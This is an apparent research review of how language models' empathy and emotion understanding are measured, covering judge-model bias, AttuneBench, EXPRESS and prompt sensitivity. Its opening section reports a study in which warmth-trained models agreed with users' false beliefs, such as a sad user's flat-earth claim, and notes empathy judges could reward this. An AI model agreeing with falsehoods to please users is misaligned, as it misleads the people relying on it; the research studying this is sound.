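A preference for warmth matters more if developers train models to satisfy it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the answers in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They then asked the models factual and medical questions, sometimes adding an emotional remark or a mistaken belief.

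| Question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the rise in errors, which must describe the worse cases, since the average for unchanged questions was 7.4.)

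The controls make warmth a convincing explanation for the higher error rates. Training on cold, direct versions of the same answers had effects ranging from a 3-point increase in errors to a 13-point decrease, so training in general wasn't the cause. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. With one exception, they also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the problem would not have shown up on those tests.

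In the preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that merely asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

Judges in emotional benchmarks could reward the change that caused these errors. Most of the scenarios have no factual claim to check, so a developer could raise a model's empathy score without noticing that the model had become more willing to agree with falsehoods. A test that rewards warmth should include users who are both sad and wrong. Warmth and agreement don't have to go together, though. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the therapist prompt made replies more soothing and less likely to endorse the user's view.

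### A judge's own family of models

When a judge prefers replies from its own family of models, it may be biased, or the replies may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that subjective tasks can't show which is true, because they have no objective answer and either preference can be justified. They therefore used tasks with checkable answers. The reply about the scan can't be checked this way, so researchers can measure a judge's preference for its own family but can't easily tell how much of it is unfair.

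To control for bias, researchers usually keep models from judging their own outputs. Chi and colleagues had Qwen and Claude models judge GPT-5.6, while other researchers use a panel of judges and exclude the scores that each judge gives itself. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, relying on a single judge can introduce bias.

The choice of judge also affects scores. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models from five families score emotional conversations. Scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of the same judge. Running one judge many times can therefore make a score look precise when another judge would give a quite different one.

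A panel of judges from several model families reduces any one family's advantage, but it doesn't remove biases the families share. The models in the study of stock phrases came from three developers and all followed much the same template, so judges from the same families might all give higher scores to responses that follow it.

### How closely judge models match people

The most detailed comparison is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three communication experts, crowd workers and three models rated 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including EPITOME. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical.

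The median agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd workers, but its table of results supports 0.33.) The model's slightly higher figure doesn't mean it was better than the experts, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than the ratings of one.

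The averages hide large differences between questions.

| What the raters judged | Two experts | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

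Gemini did best on behaviour easily seen in the text, such as asking questions. It was poor at detecting when a reply dismissed someone's feelings, which is probably one of the most important things for a judge to detect. The crowd workers were no better. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the same response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

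Results for separate aspects of empathy also vary between studies. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) found the highest agreement between a model and human raters for interpretation, at 0.75, and the lowest for emotional reactions, at 0.60. That study used therapy transcripts and measured agreement differently, with the intraclass correlation. Human raters also agreed least with each other about emotional reactions, so the model's lower agreement with them may be due to how emotional reactions are defined as much as to the model itself.

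A judge model can rank other models well and still score them too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge models with three experts with psychiatric training on replies to 1,000 counselling messages. The experts' average score for empathy was about 4.0 out of 5, and the judge models all scored it higher, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. None of them scored its own replies, so direct self-preference can't explain the difference.

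When the judges ranked the nine models on empathy, their consistency with the experts was between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. These figures are uncertain because there were so few models, and GPT-4o's could plausibly be as low as 0.33. Still, they suggest that an empathy leaderboard is more trustworthy than the scores it is based on. For safety, even the rankings were unreliable.

Judges seem to do much worse on RP-Bench. The rank correlations between its judge methods and people's votes on single replies ranged from −0.31 to −0.07, which would mean that judges slightly preferred the models people liked less. This is very weak evidence about emotion, because people voted on role-play in general, where a reply can win for a good plot twist or for keeping to the rules of the game.

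The numbers are also too noisy to support a conclusion. Only 11 of the 20 models have a rating from those votes, and the ratings span about 60 points, while the uncertainty range for a single model spans about 260. The order of the models is so uncertain that even a perfect judge could have a correlation near zero. When voters read whole conversations of 12 turns, the correlation with the judge's marks rose to 0.50. The two human rankings had a correlation of only −0.13 with each other, so a model's rank may depend as much on what people see before they vote as on who does the judging.

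### Replication instead of human ratings

If people agree only weakly, matching their ratings is a poor test of a judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues put the limit of human agreement on emotional conversations at a correlation of about 0.45. In May 2026 they proposed three checks that don't need human ratings:

- Judges from different model families should agree on how they rank the tested models.
- A finding should reappear with judges other than the one that first produced it.
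- The scores should reproduce a known order of ability among older and newer models.

The main example is restraint in giving advice. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower on this than GPT-4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10, although their overall scores were almost the same. The drop also appeared with judges from other model families, so it probably wasn't a quirk of the original judge.

As further support, the researchers report that their five judges reached a correlation of 0.84 as a group, well above the human limit of 0.45, but this compares a group with individuals. If raters agree with one another at *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of five raters' average is 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*). For people who agree at 0.45, this gives 0.80, so five people would do almost as well as the five judges.

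More seriously, judges can agree because they share an error. If all five liked stock phrases of validation, they would rank the models in much the same way, and a finding based on that preference would pass the second check too. It could also pass the third, since newer models may be better at producing the style that judges like. This is a realistic worry because all four judges in Badawi and colleagues' study overrated empathy. Averaging their scores would have produced a more stable score that was still too high.

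Huang, Liu and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a study with human raters. Their judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with people's own ratings of the support they had received or given in real conversations, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Replication is good evidence that a result isn't a fluke, but it can't show that the judges are measuring emotional skill.

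### Human raters have biases too

Human judges aren't neutral either. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe an "AI empathy choice paradox". People in their studies rated AI-written responses as more empathic than human ones and said the AI responses made them feel more heard. The AI responses mostly got higher ratings than even those of trained crisis responders. But when people could choose to receive empathy from an AI or a person, they usually chose the person.

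A rating is probably about the words, while a choice may also reflect whether someone cared enough to write them. Yet people thought the AI had put more effort into its responses, and they tended to find a response more empathic if it seemed to have taken more effort. This could be one reason people like long replies. Earlier research cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that people rate a reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. Hiding the source removes that bias from a comparison of texts, but people care about the source in real life.

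Experts aren't always the right people to ask either. For one of their datasets, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the support-seekers themselves. The crowd workers came closer to those ratings than the experts did on six of the nine questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the seekers and the crowd may both have been too generous, so this doesn't prove that the crowd understood the seekers better.

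### When style is part of the skill

Some of what looks like bias may be a reasonable judgement about expression. When LMSYS introduced style-adjusted ratings, it noted that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". This matters even more in emotional support. A judge that ignored tone would miss the main fault in a reply such as "Your mother may have a serious illness, so anxiety is expected", which acknowledges the person's fear but sounds cold.

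There is good reason not to adjust judges' scores for everything that influences them. The order of presentation and the judge's family have nothing to do with the quality of a reply, so removing their influence is safe. Length and warmth are harder to adjust for because they can be part of what makes a reply good. The short reply about the scan is good partly because it is short, and a length adjustment would treat that as irrelevant. In another conversation, someone might want a long and gentle answer.

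A model's ability to change its style to suit the person is what matters. A judge could check this by reading the model's replies to twenty different people together.

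## Conversations scored against what the participant felt and wanted

Most of the raters so far, human or machine, judge conversations they took no part in. They can rate how warm a reply sounds, but the person who received it knows what they were feeling and whether they wanted sympathy or a plan. If someone waiting for news of a parent's scan wanted a distraction, every rater could give a tender reply a high score even though it didn't meet that person's need.

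### How much outsiders miss

Li and colleagues found that models matched writers' own emotion labels better than human annotators did. The models' advantage came from naming more emotions. They found 50% of the emotions the writers had chosen (recall), compared with 29% for annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race. When a model named an emotion, the writer had chosen it 38% of the time on average (precision), which was no better than the rate for those annotators.

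Outsiders do no better at identifying participants' emotions in customer-service chats. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' labels for their own emotions with three annotators' labels, and agreement (alpha) averaged only 0.21. Outsiders often disagree with one another too, but adding more of them wouldn't close the gap between their labels and the participants' own.

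Models may judge speakers' feelings more accurately when the speakers talk about things that matter to them. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0 for arousal and 0.3 for valence, but between 0.6 and 0.8 for valence when the content was personally significant.

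Models can also infer a good deal about a writer's mood from text. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, gave GPT-5 short essays and lists of feeling words by American service workers, who had rated their own mood each time. After GPT-5 saw some rated examples, its predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The text was much less useful for predicting how a writer's mood would change by the next entry. The best system for that task used only the writer's recent ratings.

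What people want from a reply is harder to infer, because some of it never appears in the conversation. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of chatbots' replies in their own conversations. A model predicted these ratings correctly 49% of the time on a five-level scale. In their explanations, participants often mentioned expectations they had never stated to the chatbot.

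Participants know best what they felt and wanted, but an outsider reading the transcript may describe the chatbot's behaviour more accurately. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of exercise-coaching chatbots, some participants gave their highest empathy rating to a version that the researchers had deliberately made unempathetic.

### Eleven people and 200 conversations

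*AttuneBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Pareto AI and Thoughtful Lab, has reference answers from the people who took part in the conversations. Like *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, it measures mood with a 20-item questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS). Eleven people in the United States followed the same steps for each conversation:

1. They rated their current mood, giving each PANAS item a score from 1 to 7.
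2. They received a random topic, such as debt, siblings or breakups, and discussed it with one of eight models without knowing which. They could tag any turn with a PANAS emotion and its strength.
3. Afterwards, they rated their mood again and said what they had been looking for, how clear their emotions had been and how well the replies had suited them.
4. For each turn, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply gave advice before asking anything. They answered each question twice, once for what the model did and once for what they had wanted.
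5. The model received these preferences and wrote a second reply. The participant read both replies and then wrote their own ideal one.
6. They compared the three replies in pairs and chose the better one each time.

According to Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, this produced more than 50,000 annotations for the 200 conversations.

Eleven other, mostly newer models then read each conversation one turn at a time, without seeing later turns. At each turn, they predicted the participant's emotion tags and both sets of yes-or-no answers, and ranked the three replies without knowing who wrote each one. At the end, they predicted the participant's final mood and answers about the whole conversation. They also wrote their own replies, which a judge model scored, but those scores don't count towards the overall result.

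### Results for feelings and preferences

The table shows seven of the eleven models. The last column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a model ranks the replies in the same order as the participant, −1 if it ranks them in reverse order and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

| Model | Emotion tags (F1) | What the chat model did | What the participant wanted | Preferred reply in a pair | Ranking of replies (tau) |
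|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.140 | 84% | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |
| MiMo-v2-Pro | 0.138 | 85% | 80% | 60% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.141 | 85% | 82% | 54% | 0.02 |
| Mistral Large | 0.137 | 86% | 83% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.133 | 86% | 82% | 50% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.138 | 84% | 80% | 47% | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.106 | 86% | 82% | 45% | −0.13 |

The models barely differ on exact emotion matching. Ten of the eleven had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and none found more than a quarter of the emotions that participants had tagged. Part of the reason is the PANAS list, which includes both "scared" and "afraid" but not "sad", "lonely", "angry" or "relieved". *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, an earlier page about the project, quotes a participant who wrote that a TikTok comment about couples who start dating young had "scared" them. If they had tagged this as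 "afraid", a model that answered "scared" would have got no credit.

A second measure gives partial credit for emotions with similar valence and arousal, but scores are still only 0.23 to 0.28. Even a mediocre guess should earn more than that, so the models and participants probably often disagreed about whether there was anything to tag. Tagging was optional, so a blank could mean nothing had changed or the participant didn't bother to tag it.

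The yes-or-no scores look much better but are hard to interpret. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* lists chance performance as about 50%. Most people would rather a chatbot didn't moralise or repeat its advice, so a program that always gave the most common answer to each question could probably score well above 50% without reading the conversation.

All eleven models were 3 to 8 percentage points better at predicting what the chat model had done than what the participant had wanted. Pareto treats this as a sign that a model can follow a conversation and still miss what the user wanted from it. That seems plausible, but a person's wishes are also harder to see in the text than whether a reply contained a question.

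The models differed most in predicting the preferred reply. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly in 64.6% of pairs, against a chance level of 50%. Five models had a negative tau, meaning their rankings were negatively correlated with the participants' on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tau close to zero and performed at about chance level. GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4 picked the wrong reply more often than the right one.

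### What goes into the composite score

The composite score combines three averages, each roughly on a scale from 0 to 1:

Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E is the average of the two emotion-tag scores. V is the average of the two yes-or-no scores and the preferred-reply score. H covers the whole conversation, including the final mood and the participant's ratings of the chat model.

For Claude Opus 4.6, E = (0.138 + 0.250)/2 = 0.194 and V = (0.844 + 0.774 + 0.637)/3 = 0.752. The paper doesn't list H, but working backwards from the composite gives about 0.475. The three parts contribute 4.7, 36.8 and 12.8 points, for a total of 54.3.

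That is the highest score of the eleven, and Grok 4 has the lowest, 50.1. The emotion recognition score, E, hardly affects the ranking, because its best and worst values differ by only 0.6 points after weighting. The preferred-reply score is one of three parts of V, but it can change a model's score by 3.2 points. The last column below shows the result when V includes only the yes-or-no scores.

| Model | E | V | H (estimated) | Composite | Composite without preferred replies |
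|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.194 | 0.752 | 0.475 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.201 | 0.738 | 0.472 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.198 | 0.752 | 0.446 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.206 | 0.727 | 0.458 | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.182 | 0.709 | 0.487 | 52.2 | 58.6 |

Without the preferred-reply score, GPT-5.5 and Qwen would share first place among the eleven models, while Opus 4.6 would fall to about sixth and Opus 4.7 from third to eighth. If H counted for 80% of the total and the other parts for 10% each, Qwen would lead. If E counted for 80% instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be almost level at the top.

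One question may also be faulty. When participants had found the replies only partly suitable, the models had to predict what had felt off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero and Opus 4.7 almost zero, although random guesses should sometimes be right. This looks more like a formatting or scoring problem than a lack of insight. The question is worth up to 2.25 points of the composite, more than half the gap between first and last place.

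The leaderboard page recommends looking at the separate scores instead of relying on the composite. That is good advice, especially since other studies also suggest that these abilities are partly separate.

### How much the design can support

Three of the eleven participants held 128 of the 200 conversations, so the results depend heavily on a few people's tastes. The researchers therefore also ranked the models separately for each participant. One of the two Opus models was best at predicting preferred replies for seven of the eleven people, so the Opus models' lead isn't due to one unusual person. Three of the four exceptions had held ten conversations or fewer. But Opus 4.7's accuracy ranged from 54% to 78% across participants, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst models overall.

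The small sample is a bigger problem for comparisons between groups of participants. The partial-credit emotion score was 0.31 for people with no mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for people with one, which Pareto calls a worrying finding. The published counts imply that one person held 50 of the 93 conversations in the diagnosed group, and that two people held 78 of the 107 in the other. The gap would be worrying if it applied to people with diagnoses in general, but most of the comparison rests on these three people, who may have used the tags differently.

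The conversations are also unevenly split among the chat models, with GPT-4o mini taking part in 119 of them. This seems to matter less, because when the researchers ranked the eleven tested models separately for each chat model, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.82.

Participants wrote their ideal reply after reading two by a model and could borrow ideas from both, so what they wanted may partly reflect what they had just read. They probably also tended to prefer their own reply. If so, a model could score well by recognising the human-written reply, without identifying what the participant wanted. A model that favours polished, sympathetic prose could instead score below chance. Scoring the comparisons between the two model-written replies separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

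Self-reports are also noisy. In a small pilot, three people tried to predict participants' answers for seven conversations, one of which happened to be a predictor's own from weeks earlier. That person reproduced only 80% of their original yes-or-no preferences and 60% of their choices between replies, and gave a different answer about how well the replies had suited them. One conversation can't establish a ceiling, but it suggests that a perfect score isn't realistic and that models at about 80% on the yes-or-no preferences may not have much room to improve.

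Across all seven conversations, the three people picked the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, while the models averaged 54%. So some people, but not all, can probably do better than most models at this.

The conversations may not always show how someone behaves when they need support. Some participants described past events as if they were current. Each turn also required so much annotation that 162 of the 200 conversations had no more than six turns. In 78 conversations, the participant's mood hardly changed, so the models had little to track.

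### EXPRESS: the words writers choose for themselves

AttuneBench participants had only 20 emotion words to choose from. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using words people had already chosen for themselves. Its benchmark, EXPRESS, contains nearly 34,000 passages from Reddit posts in which the writer names a feeling, as in "I feel embarrassed" or "I am grateful". The writers used 251 different emotion words. A program hides the emotion word in each passage, and the model has to supply it.

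In zero-shot tests, GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. That is quite good with so many possible words, but RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, got 32%. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so EXPRESS seems to test skill at guessing a writer's vocabulary as well as understanding of their feelings.

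Many of the errors are near misses. Models often wrote "grateful" for "thankful" and "afraid" for "terrified". To allow for synonyms, Shu and colleagues also compared the words' associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o matched all ten associations in 39% of cases, but this measure has problems of its own. It counts "afraid" as a mismatch for "scared". (The paper gives "angry" and "furious" as an example of a pair that matches, but also lists them among the mismatches.)

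The hidden word isn't always the writer's own feeling either. One published example, which reads like a short story, describes a parent's relief when a judge sentences their son to death.

Shu and colleagues then had three emotion experts read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different associations. The experts chose the word that fitted better, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. In the other 27, they thought both fitted or couldn't agree. Overall agreement between the experts was low (kappa of 0.21).

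This could mean that many of GPT-4o's "errors" were reasonable readings of the post, or that the experts, like other outsiders, lacked information that the writer had. The experts tended to choose the writer's word when it suited the surrounding details, and GPT-4o's when it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of the emotion. If the experts had set the reference answers, GPT-4o would have been right slightly more often than wrong in these cases. Researchers could test this better by asking the writers whether GPT-4o's word also describes how they felt.

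## How prompt wording, answer format and language change the score

A model's score on an emotion test depends partly on how researchers phrase the question. Li (2025), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on transcripts of acted dialogues from IEMOCAP. Li prompted the model to predict the emotion from a list of four (angry, happy, neutral and sad) without explaining its answer. Its accuracy, averaged over the four emotions, was 44.5%. Accuracy fell to 41.1% when Li replaced "Predict" with "Select", and to 40.9% when Li moved "angry" from first to third in the list.

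These drops are about as large as the effects researchers usually want to measure. The same model lost only 2.7 points when it read automatic transcripts with about one word in eight wrong. Li also tried several additions to the prompt meant to help. The most effective single addition was discouraging messages, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set", which raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Swapping one verb can cancel out that gain, so it is hard to interpret.

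Psychologists expect two versions of a test with the same content to give about the same score, a property called parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, treats sensitivity to prompt wording and answer format as a failure of this reliability. It cites a study in which trivial changes, such as different option labels, could make models change more than 70% of their answers.

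### Are newer models less sensitive?

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) reports the closest test on current models. The test asked models whether each of 12,633 social media texts in five languages expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear, using four prompts that differed in wording and order of options. Two of the systems below, Jev and Strands Decider 2B, are "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

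| Model | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation across prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.67 | about 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.57 | 7.3 |

A point here is 0.01 of macro F1. Li's three results have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the effect of prompt wording seems to have shrunk for the better models but not for small general ones. This comparison is rough because the texts, emotions and scoring differ. With four prompts, the best and worst scores are typically about two standard deviations apart, which would be nearly 3 points for GPT-6 Luna and 15 for Qwen3.5-2B. On one set of 163 Italian comments, Qwen3.5-2B's best and worst prompts were 31 points apart.

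Small size doesn't fully explain the instability. Strands Decider 2B was far more stable than Qwen3.5-2B, although the two have the same base model. Strands Decider 2B was trained further to choose between options. Qwen3.5-2B was just as unstable when Piccolo and colleagues read its option probabilities instead of its written answers, so the further training must have made the difference.

Some of the remaining variation does not come from the prompt. When the researchers ran the same prompts again, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer only 95% of the time. Its standard deviation between identical runs was 0.9 points, about the same as the 0.8 points they attributed to the prompt. A researcher who tried two prompts once each could easily mistake random variation for an effect of wording.

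### The list of emotions

Some models favour an option because of its position. Qwen3.5-2B chose the first of the four options about 36% of the time, although each emotion came first equally often. If a benchmark always lists sadness first, a model like this will correctly label more of the sad texts than it otherwise would, and fewer of the others. Piccolo and colleagues dealt with this by putting each emotion in each position once across the four prompts. The preference then affects all four emotions equally, and researchers can measure it. For GPT-6 Luna and the decision models, each position's share of the answers was within 1.4 percentage points of the expected 25%.

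Including or omitting the list of labels matters much more. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) tested seven small open models on about 36,000 GoEmotions comments, each with a single reference label. They asked for the emotion first without a list, then with a list of all 28 labels, seven broader ones, or only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The table shows macro F1 for four of the models, and the last column shows how many answers matched no label.

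| Model | No list | 28 labels | 7 labels | 4 labels | Unusable answers, without and with the 28 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 49%, 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 29%, 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 37%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 19%, 3% |

Without a list of emotions to choose from, Llama 3.2 1B responded to "Btw–I love your flair!" with "Positive Emotional State", which is a reasonable description, but the reference answer is "love". The list mostly seems to help models give an answer the scoring program accepts. Iyer and colleagues found that supplying it barely changed how the comments grouped by emotion in the models' internal activations.

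The higher scores on shorter lists are also partly an effect of scoring. When the researchers converted answers chosen from 28 labels into the four broad groups, five of the six larger models scored at least as well as they did when choosing from four labels directly. So a model that scores 0.25 with 28 labels and 0.41 with four hasn't necessarily understood the comments any better with the shorter list.

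### The form of the answer

A prompt can ask for one emotion or for several. The prompt used by Inoshita and colleagues allowed several, and its first example answer contained two, which may have encouraged models to name more than one. Suppose the only correct label for a comment is gratitude, and a model answers "gratitude" and "joy". Its precision for that comment is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The same model might have answered only "gratitude", for an F1 of 1, if the prompt had asked for one emotion.

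*Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (Pajón-Sanmartín, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of prompt on 16,000 texts labelled with six emotions. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| What the prompt asked for | Gemma 1.1 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emotion's name | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| A percentage for each emotion | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| A number that stands for the emotion | 16 | 47 | 51 |
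| A six-digit code, such as 000001 for sadness | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| The opposite emotion | 6 | 16 | 27 |

All three models scored below chance with the six-digit codes, although they could name the emotion in more than half of the texts, so the code was evidently what caused the difficulty. Asking for the opposite emotion is also a poor test of comprehension, since it is unclear what the opposite of surprise would be.

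The percentages are more relevant to existing benchmarks, because SECEU and EQ-Bench also ask for several numbers at once. Gemma and GPT-3.5 lost about 10 points when they had to give percentages, while Llama 3 lost only one. The answer format could therefore change how these models rank even if their understanding of the texts stayed the same. All three models are old, and current ones probably handle numbers and codes much better.

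### Descriptions, examples and reasoning

Researchers can also explain the labels in the prompt. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash label Americans' answers to a survey question about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. They tested prompts with every combination of label descriptions, a note about how common each label should be, and examples. They also varied how many answers the model labelled at once, from 1 to 300. GPT-4o's weighted F1 ranged from about 0.75 to 0.90. Adding one kind of information to the barest prompt usually gave most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes lowered the score.

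Examples helped in Li's study too. With a longer prompt that also asked Llama 2 7B to correct transcription errors and explain its answer, accuracy was 49.7% without examples, 50.7% with five and 54.4% with ten. Replacing the examples with the 25 preceding lines of conversation raised accuracy to 62.5%, so two studies' IEMOCAP accuracies may not be comparable if one gave the model more of the conversation. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites research in which reordering a prompt's examples caused large changes in accuracy, and the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another.

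Asking models to reason before answering had mixed results. With Li's short prompt, it lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 44.5% to 43.8%, and the model often described the speaker's tone of voice although it had only the words. With the longer prompt, which included information about loudness, pitch and speaking rate, reasoning raised accuracy from 47.5% to 49.7%. On EmoBench, GPT-4 didn't benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Both models are too old for us to tell from these results whether reasoning helps current ones, and Piccolo and colleagues ran their tests with reasoning turned off.

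### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Some of the highest figures for prompt sensitivity may come from prompts that don't properly state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, February 2026) argues that many studies use such prompts. It compares ten of them with ten clear ones on each of seven datasets, including ISEAR, which covers seven emotions.

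An unclear prompt for ISEAR gives the text and then an unfinished sentence, such as "The emotional tone here is". A model could reasonably continue with "bittersweet", which isn't one of the seven labels. To get an answer anyway, researchers often compare the probabilities the model assigns to each label as the next word and choose the label with the highest. For Llama 3.1 8B, Pecher and colleagues found that these probabilities mostly ranged from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹. The method was comparing words the model would almost never have written, so a small change in wording could easily reorder them.

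The clear prompts state the task and list the allowed labels. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, they reduced the average spread of scores from 20–30% to 2–3%. The results were less consistent for emotion, where two of the smaller or older models sometimes did worse on ISEAR with the clear prompts than with the unclear ones when the answer came from label probabilities. The most reliable remedy was to add two examples per label and use a model trained to follow instructions.

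This is a good reason to distrust sensitivity figures from unfinished sentences, but it can't explain all of the sensitivity. Li's prompt gave a chat model the task and all four options, and accuracy still fell when one word changed. Piccolo and colleagues even described each emotion, yet Qwen3.5-2B's scores varied widely. Clear instructions are necessary, but researchers still need to test more than one version.

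### Default tone and requested emotion

Prompts matter even more in tests of expression, because a model's usual tone may be a poor guide to what it can write. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "They went to the pub without me again", and gets a calm, considerate reply. The same chatbot might write a convincingly bitter message if asked to play the friend who was left out.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have states that work like pleasant or unpleasant feelings, describes two kinds of role. One is the assistant character, which developers refine during training and the model tends to adopt by default. The other is a temporary role that a user asks the model to play, such as a pirate. A flat reply may therefore come from the assistant character's manner, from a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts), or from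 an inability to write emotionally.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) compared two models' default tone with their tone when the system prompt included the line "You are very emotional." Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the emotion in each reply, and the researchers checked whether the label matched the emotion in the user's message. By default, the models sounded professional and expressed little negative emotion. With the extra line, both replied sadly to many more of the sad messages, but also to more messages that weren't sad, so precision for sadness fell substantially.

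The models could express more emotion than their default replies showed. The extra line made them more emotional but not much better at choosing which emotion to express. However, the test treats a matching emotion as correct, which is a weakness because a sad reply to a frightened person might be kind. The extra line also asked only for emotion in general, so a fuller comparison would add a third version of the prompt that names the emotion and the role, such as "You are a friend who is hurt and trying to hide it."

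If a model writes flatly by default but convincingly when playing the role, the flatness probably comes from its default tone. If it writes flatly in both cases, it may lack the ability to express emotion, but the prompt could still be the cause. For example, GPT-3.5 turbo did much better in Ishikawa and Yoshino's test when the prompt named the emotion instead of giving its coordinates.

Someone choosing a chatbot for a helpline needs to know how it replies by default, while a novelist needs to know what it can write on request. Benchmark designers should state which of these they measure.

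### Languages and emotion words

The language of the instructions can change the score even when the texts stay the same. Piccolo and colleagues wrote their instructions in Italian, then translated them into German, Spanish and French to match the texts in those languages. The table shows the change in macro F1 on those texts.

| Model | Change with instructions in the text's language, in points |
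|---|---|
| Jev | +0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.2 |

English instructions didn't help Qwen3.5-2B. Its score across all the datasets changed by less than a point, its preference for the first option got stronger, and its unusable answers rose from 6 to 178 out of about 50,000. A researcher who used English instructions for every language, as many do, would have underestimated this model on languages other than English.

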